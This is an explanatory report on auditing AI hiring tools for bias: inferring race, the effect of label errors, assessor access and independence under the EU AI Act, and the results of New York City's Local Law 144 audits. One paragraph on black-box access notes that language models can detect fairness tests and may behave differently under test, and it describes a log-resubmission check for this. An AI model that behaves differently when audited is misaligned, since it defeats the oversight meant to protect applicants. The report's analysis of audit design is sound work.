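The simplest way to learn applicants' ethnicity is to ask them. Self-report records the group a person identifies with, and an employer can store the answers where recruiters cannot see them. But some applicants will decline, particularly if they suspect the answer could count against them. Even when only 5% of answers are missing, the gap can be much less certain, as the earlier example of 100 applicants who did not state their sex showed.

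A trusted third party, such as a statistical office, could make people more willing to answer. Applicants would give their details directly to that body, which would combine them with decisions from many employers. This would also help assessors test for unfairness to groups that are too small to test at one firm. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so the third party would need its own legal ground, such as explicit consent. It would also hold a large store of sensitive data, and a single leak could expose everyone in it.

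The remaining option is to infer the attribute. A common American method is *BIFSG*, short for Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, on which Colorado's draft rule for life insurers relied. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for first name and address:

$$P(r\mid s,f,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(f\mid r)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(f\mid r')\,P(g\mid r')}$$

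Here *r* is a racial or ethnic group, *s* the surname, *f* the first name and *g* the neighbourhood. *P*(*f*|*r*) is the share of the group with that first name, and *P*(*g*|*r*) the share who live in that neighbourhood. The formula assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same group.

In the 2010 US census, about 48% of people with the surname Williams were Black and 46% were white. Suppose an applicant named Williams has a first name that is twice as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, but the share of white Americans who live in her neighbourhood is four times the share of Black Americans who do. Ignoring other groups, the weights are 48 × 2 = 96 for Black and 46 × 4 = 184 for white, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 96 ÷ 280, or 34%. An assessor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would count her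 as white.

The method depends on US census tables, and many EU countries have no equivalent. Inferring sensitive facts also doesn't avoid the rules on sensitive data, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact count as sensitive.

#### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose a tool selects 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 40% of 1,000 Black applicants. The method used to infer race labels 30% of the Black applicants as white and 10% of the white applicants as Black. Assume that, within each true group, the tool selects mislabelled and correctly labelled people at the same rate.

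| | Labelled white | Labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 450 of 900 selected | 50 of 100 selected |
| Black applicants | 120 of 300 selected | 280 of 700 selected |
| Everyone with the label | 570 of 1,200 (47.5%) | 330 of 800 (41.3%) |

The true gap is 10 points and the measured gap is about 6. Each label now covers a mixture of the two groups, so the measured rates move towards each other. Under the same assumption, the general result is

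$$\text{measured gap}=(a+b-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

where *a* is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, and *b* the share of people labelled white who are white. In the example, these are 87.5% and 75%, so the measured gap is 62.5% of the true one. A tool with a true gap of 7 points would appear to have a gap of 4.4, and with enough applicants it would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. Collecting more data would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong answer.

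If the assessor knows the error rates, it can divide the measured gap and its confidence interval by 0.625. This widens the interval, so the test needs about two and a half times as many applicants to reach the same precision.

The bias can also go the other way, because the errors are not random. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2024), Argyle and Barber examined an older version of the method that uses only surname and address. They found high error rates for some racial groups. Members of minorities who lived in wealthy, highly educated areas were especially likely to be labelled as white.

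Suppose the hiring tool favours people from such areas. It selects 54% of the 300 Black applicants wrongly labelled white and 34% of the other 700, so the overall rate for Black applicants is still 40%. It selects 32% of the 100 white applicants wrongly labelled Black and 52% of the rest, so the overall rate for white applicants is still 50%. The measured rates are then 52.5% for people labelled white and 33.8% for people labelled Black. The gap appears to be almost 19 points, nearly twice the true gap of 10.

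Estimates based on inferred race can overstate or understate a disparity in real data. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues inferred race from location in a set of US mortgage applications. When they assigned applicants to a group whenever the probability passed a cut-off, they generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. When they split each applicant between groups according to the probabilities, so that Ms Williams would count as 0.34 of a Black applicant, they tended to understate it.

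An assessor should not certify a tool on inferred attributes alone. It could ask a random sample of applicants to state their ethnicity, use the answers to estimate the errors in the inferred attributes, and check whether those errors are related to the tool's decisions. Without this check, inferred attributes are still useful for deciding where to investigate.

### What should the assessor be able to examine?

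Providers have reason to limit what outsiders see, since a model's details can reveal trade secrets, personal data or security weaknesses. Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access. The table applies them to the hiring tool and splits the last kind in two.

| Access to | What the assessor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How many women are in the records, and who was labelled "qualified" | How the finished tool treats women |
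| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to optimise, such as resemblance to past hires | The same |
| Model outline, without its learned values | Which inputs the tool uses, and how its parts fit together | The same |
| Trained model, by queries only | The tool's decision on any application the assessor submits | Why the developer built it that way |
| Trained model, with its learned values | Also its inner workings | The developer's reasoning |

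Assessors can't learn a tool's actual decisions from its training data, training procedure or outline, because very different models can share any of these. But each can still expose problems early. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, as the company's data scientists found, but the problem went undetected until 2019. An earlier look at the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

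Cen and Alur conclude that an assessor needs at least *black-box access*, meaning it can submit inputs of its choice and see the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The results apply to the particular model on sale, and the provider does not have to reveal its code. An assessor can also run the same test on tools with different internal designs, before anyone uses them on real applicants.

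They add that an AI system cannot misreport its preferences during an audit, as a human recruiter might. This is true only if the assessor queries the version that applicants face and the tool does not behave differently under test. Language models can often detect a fairness test, as the experiment with ranked candidates showed. An assessor can check by resubmitting a few hundred randomly chosen applications from ordinary use and comparing the new decisions with those in the log.

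Queries do not establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a gap between groups does not show how to repair the tool or whether it misjudged a particular applicant. Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits and that looking inside the model can be more informative. For the hiring tool, what the assessor needs depends on what the certificate covers. Queries and a realistic set of applications are enough to measure selection rates. To judge whether a penalty for career breaks is justified, the assessor also needs the list of inputs and the developer's reasons for including them.

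The AI Act restricts access to the model more than access to the data. A notified body examining a system's technical documentation under Annex VII can have full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can get the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed. Making parameters a last resort is sensible, but a fairness assessor should not have to wait for permission to query the model. Annex VII also does not explain how full access to the data fits with Article 4a's ban on sharing.

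### Whose applications should the test use?

A test result applies to the population that the data represent, so the source of the applications matters as much as their number.

| Source | Whom the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Past applicants to its customers | An average can conceal one employer's gap, and the provider controls the records |
| Deployer's records | Applicants to that employer | There may be too few people for a clear verdict |
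| Assessor's independent sample | The wider population from which it was drawn | That population may differ from any one employer's applicants |
| Constructed applications | Nobody in particular | They show the effect of a changed name or phrase, but not selection rates |

Suppose a provider pools records from ten employers of equal size, each with as many men as women. If the gap between men and women is 1 point at nine of them and 11 points at the tenth, the pooled gap is 2 points. The tool might pass a test on the pooled data even though women who apply to the tenth employer face an 11-point gap. The assessor should check how much the gap varies between employers before certifying the tool for all of them.

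An assessor can also test the tool on an independent sample, which the provider cannot have tuned it to. For example, the assessor might draw applications for warehouse jobs from a public employment service. If the assessor reported the results separately for each type of job, an employer could recalculate the overall gap for its own mix of applicants. The sample would not normally include applicants' later performance at work, so it would be much less useful for comparing error rates.

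The purpose for which records were collected also limits what they cover. *Article 10* requires a provider's data governance to cover how data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. These details would show, for example, that a file came from an interview-scheduling system and therefore left out everyone rejected before that stage.

Whatever the source, the assessor should choose the sample. The provider should give the assessor the complete log of applications, or access to it, and the assessor should draw cases from it at random. Comparing the log's total with the employers' own counts would reveal many omissions. The provider should also keep a log of every fairness test it runs, including those it abandons, with the date, version and data used. Together with a plan deposited in advance, these records make it much harder for the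 provider to present a favourable selection of cases or tests as the full set.

For a hiring tool, the strongest evidence would combine a random sample of the provider's records with a smaller independent sample. If the two samples showed clearly different gaps between groups, the assessor would have to find out why before issuing a certificate.

### Who pays the assessor?

Cen and Alur distinguish an *external* auditor, hired by the audited company, from a *third-party* auditor, such as a regulator or journalist, who is not hired by the company. Notified bodies are external auditors in this sense, because the provider chooses and pays them. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to providers. All four work for Germany's national accreditation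 body but write in their own names.

Experimental evidence indicates that how auditors are appointed, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. Fairness audits also leave more room for honest disagreement than smokestack readings do.

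A fairness scheme could copy most of this. Providers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the authority would assign an accredited assessor, and a second assessor would repeat a random share of the tests. A limit on how long one assessor may serve the same provider would also help. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, sets such a limit at ten consecutive years.

A public body could also do the assessments, and the 2026 amendments provide for this in limited cases. The Commission will be responsible for pre-sale assessments of systems that its AI Office supervises and for which the Act requires an outside assessor. This removes the commercial relationship, but the Commission will need staff who can do the work.

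### Who checks the assessor?

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that keeps monitoring the certifiers it accredits. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence, but it may cover the wrong skill. Jacobs and colleagues explain that EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 concerns audits of management systems, so a body accredited only under that standard has not shown that it can assess a technical system. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers certifiers of products, services and processes.

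Even the better standard is very general. A body could be good at certifying products without employing anyone who knows what an equivalence test is. The codes for designating notified bodies do not address this, because they describe the product, the biometric use and the underlying technology but have no category for bias testing.

A fairness scheme should therefore set its own requirement. The accreditation body could plant known gaps, some within the margin and some beyond it, in several datasets and ask each applicant for a verdict on every dataset. Testing laboratories already take part in similar comparisons. The datasets should include small groups, missing answers and wrong labels, because an applicant who can only divide one selection rate by another would probably do well on clean data.

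Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor must examine both the system and the organisation behind it, because one inspection of a system that keeps learning proves little. Annex VII provides for both examinations and for continued monitoring of the provider's quality management. The internal control procedure for hiring tools includes only one check of the quality management system.

### Are there enough assessors?

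Capacity is a problem even for the systems that do need a notified body. Each member state must name the authorities that designate these bodies and supervise the market. According to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the responsible authorities were clear in 9 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6 as of 17 June 2026.

*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, feared a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices. In May 2026, Team-NB estimated that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, because EU and national implementing rules had to come first. On that timetable, no medical device body would hold a full designation under the AI Act before 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish and update a list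 of notified bodies, so their number will be easy to follow.

According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This temporary permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's duties start to apply to those products, so a body that relied on it alone would lose its authority to assess the AI just as demand was rising.

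Germany's parliament has passed a law to implement the Act. The TÜV association, which represents German testing companies, welcomed the law and called for effective designation procedures to be created quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). TÜV companies and members of Team-NB would earn money from this work, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, but they are well placed to know how many qualified people they employ.

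The shortage is more basic for hiring tools because the designation codes do not cover employment. If the Commission made outside assessment compulsory for recruitment now, providers would have no designated body to apply to. Voluntary certifiers could start sooner, and their early cases would show how many statisticians the work requires.

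## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Few employers have published one, and many of the published audits are missing sex or race data for so many applicants that readers cannot tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which the city enacted in late 2021. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. It places no duties on the tools' vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

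### What the law requires

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer does one of three things with that output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
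- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The law covers the hiring tool in the running example if an employer interviews exactly the people the tool selects. The same software would fall outside the law if recruiters also rated every CV and gave their ratings the same weight as the tool's.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios for 23 groups (two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their fourteen combinations). The rule does not require confidence intervals.

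The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers need not act on audit results. Other discrimination laws still apply, but Local Law 144 itself relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with bad results, which should give employers and vendors a reason to improve.

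### Why the median can mislead

Some tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. Audits of these tools report the *scoring rate*, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, their scoring rate is 48%.

The median gives auditors a common cut-off, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the audit's impact ratio is 1.00. If the 100 highest scorers are 80 men and 20 women, an employer that interviews only those 100 selects 8% of men and 2% of women, a ratio of 0.25. An audit can also overstate the disparity, when a gap near the median disappears among the top scorers.

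In January 2023, before the city adopted the rule, the auditing company Holistic AI warned it of a related weakness. The measure could give misleading results if scores clustered around two separate values, according to the comments on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues published the first systematic count in *Null Compliance* (2024). About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

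These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have decided that their tool did not influence hiring decisions enough to fall under the law. Others may have emailed their notices or posted their audits where the students did not find them. Still others may have been unaware of the law, looking for an auditor, or withholding an audit they had already paid for. Only an investigator who knew how each employer used its software could tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can observe compliance but not non-compliance.

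Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one. Published audits may therefore show better results than unpublished ones.

The published results are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it. The study's 13 unique reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. This could be because the tools were fairly even-handed or because employers with worse results published nothing.

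### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors and 11 auditors. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software often uses AI, but some of it would fall outside the law.

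The six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work because the city keeps no public collection of audits. They searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. They had to leave out one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it.

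#### Whose data the audits used

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the data source for the remaining 9%.

The rule allows test data when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it never defines that term. The employer must explain how the test data was produced, but the data need not resemble real applicants. Some of the audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, which should show almost no difference between groups however biased the tool is. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

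Historical data had a different weakness, because an auditor may pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. A small average gap can hide a large one at a single firm, as the earlier example of ten employers showed.

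Some reports from different employers contained identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The rule permits this, but a reader who found all four reports might mistake them for four separate pieces of evidence.

#### What the ratios showed

About 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is broadly consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 61% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one. All of the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

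The ratios were also hard to compare. Under the rule's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that was higher, generally because the auditor had used a different comparison group. For two tools that looked for cheating in job tests, "selection" was the unfavourable result, so a low ratio favoured the group.

Basic facts were often missing. The researchers could not find the type of job for 62% of the audits or the date of first use for 86%, although the law requires employers to publish that date. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. The employers behind the other 12 may have broken the rule requiring yearly audits or stopped using the tool. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before.

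One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on any point.

### How much could the missing data matter?

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to state how many people they left out, but not to work out how including them could change the result.

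Gerchick and colleagues did this with a simple calculation. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* people have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected every one of them and highest if it had selected them all:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the reported rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

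In the example audit in the city's rule, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), a ratio of 0.84. According to a note, the audit left out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 26.6% (170 of 640) and the ratio to 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

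The table gives the range for three groups, assuming that both sex and race are unknown for all 250 people. The last column instead assumes that the 250 are split among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, so that 38 of them are Black.

| Group | Reported ratio | All 250 belong to the group | The 250 resemble the other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
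| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

People with missing data make up less than a tenth of the total, but only 41 applicants are recorded as Native American, so the ratio for that group could be almost anything.

In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, most of the reported ratios were above 0.8. But 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group in question, and 28% could have been if the missing people resembled the rest. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

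The researchers offer the wider range as a demonstration and think it unlikely that all the missing people belong to one group. The assumption behind the narrower range is also doubtful, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

The worst case lies outside even the wider range, because that range holds the other groups' rates constant. Suppose 180 of the missing people in the specimen were Black and rejected, and 70 were Native American and selected. The selection rates would be 30% for Black applicants and 79% for Native American applicants. Native American applicants would then become the comparison group, and the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.38.

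An employer could narrow the range because it knows how many of the missing people the tool selected. If the tool selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 rejected people could be added to the Black applicants. If the other groups' rates are held constant, the range for Black applicants' ratio shrinks from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this selection rate, which the rule does not require.

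### What the researchers recommend

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, three of which would make audits easier to find and use. Employers would submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also keep old audits available and use a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

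Four recommendations concern the analysis. Auditors should cover more characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy, and get more access to the system itself. They should calculate how missing data could change the results. They should also explain how they pooled the data and measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use.

The other three recommendations concern responsibility. Auditors who give an overall verdict should follow published guidelines. The report should name the people at the company who reviewed the results and explain how the company acts on them. Employers should have to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the agency should penalise those that do not.

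A public register looks like the cheapest of these recommendations, and it would have saved the researchers much of their searching. It would not end null compliance by itself, because an employer could still decide that its tool did not belong on the register. The recommendation on missing data would improve the reports without making anyone more willing to state their race.

### How well did the city enforce the law?

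In June 2025, the then commissioner of the department that enforces the law told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, described an "education-first approach" and said that there had been few complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The audit found that there were so few complaints partly because of the system for handling them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's complaints line, were misdirected and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,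 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

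The 17 are potential violations, and the department has not agreed to investigate them all. The 32 employers came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison does not show how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more use of the technology office, and closer reviews of audits, including interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

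That refusal matters because an applicant rarely knows that a tool has ranked her, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues had written that it does not. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement.

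#### What changed in 2026

The rule appears unchanged, since the city's official page still shows the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

The department has changed more than the rule has. Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January. The first priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its main concerns. In a speech on AI that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing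 laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

It is less clear that any of this has reached hiring tools. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. They also describe a new Connecticut law on automated employment decisions that takes effect in October 2027. It draws on New York's law but requires notices instead of bias audits.

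### Which problems would better enforcement solve?

Several of the law's problems would remain even if every employer obeyed the rule exactly, although critics often blame poor enforcement for its disappointing results.

| Problem | Would strict enforcement solve it? |
|---|---|
| Employers with covered tools publish nothing | Mostly, if inspectors can see how employers use the tools |
| Employers avoid the law by giving a tool slightly less weight | No, because the definition allows it |
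| Summaries omit the date of first use | Yes |
| Test data bear no relation to real applicants | Partly, because employers must describe the data but can still use them |
| Pooled data hide an employer's own results | No |
| Scoring rates ignore the cut-off in use | No |
| The sex or race of many applicants is unknown | No, because the rule requires only a count |
| Ratios depend on a handful of people | No, because the rule requires no measure of uncertainty |

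The city's own example for scoring tools, which covers 168 applicants scored for "culture fit", illustrates the last problem. Of the 12 Asian women, 3 scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If one more had scored above it, the ratio would be 0.44. The comparison rate of 75% comes from 16 Hispanic men and 4 Pacific Islander men.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it can also remove the only sign of a possible disparity. In the specimen for selection tools, Native American women are the only one of the fourteen combined groups with a ratio below 0.80, at 0.79. They make up just 17 of the 2,571 applicants, which is far too few to show a violation but also few enough for the auditor to omit the ratio.

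Stricter enforcement alone would therefore produce more audits with the same weaknesses, while improving only the statistical rule would help only the few audits that employers choose to publish. The two failures also reinforce each other, since a department without statistical expertise is unlikely to notice a ratio calculated from random numbers.

### Would a certificate before sale work better?

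New York's experience is only partly relevant to a certificate that a provider needs before it can sell a tool. The city regulates employers and requires them to disclose audit results, but it accepts any result. A certification scheme would regulate providers and could refuse them a certificate.

Applying the requirement to the provider would remove much of the uncertainty about scope. A product sold to rank applicants would need a certificate regardless of how much weight each employer gave its rankings, and a buyer could check for one. Providers would still have some discretion, because they could describe a product as an aid to recruiters that does not rank applicants, perhaps to use the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory work.

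The evidence on data is less encouraging. Before its first sale, a tool has no historical records in New York's sense, so the assessor would have to use test data, the source of some of the worst audits. Test data can be much better than random numbers, though. The rule counts any data that did not come from real use of the tool as test data, including genuine old applications that an assessor runs through the tool for the first time. The New York audits do not rule out testing before sale, but they show that a certification rule has to specify which test data are acceptable.

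They also show that an independent auditor is of little use if nobody recorded the applicants' sex and race. The law quickly created a market for audits, with at least 11 auditors at work in its first 16 months. But the required calculations are simple divisions, so the number of auditors is weak evidence that enough people could carry out equivalence tests on small groups.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because no comparable audits exist from before 2023. Reports also often omit the tool's version number, so a change in its ratios from one year to the next could reflect a new model, different applicants or a different selection of data.

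New York's experience also doesn't show how providers would behave if a bad result could stop a sale. They would have more reason to fix their tools, but also more reason to choose flattering data. Some of the city's audits used data that were very unlikely to produce a bad result, even though no result would have forced anyone to stop using the tool.
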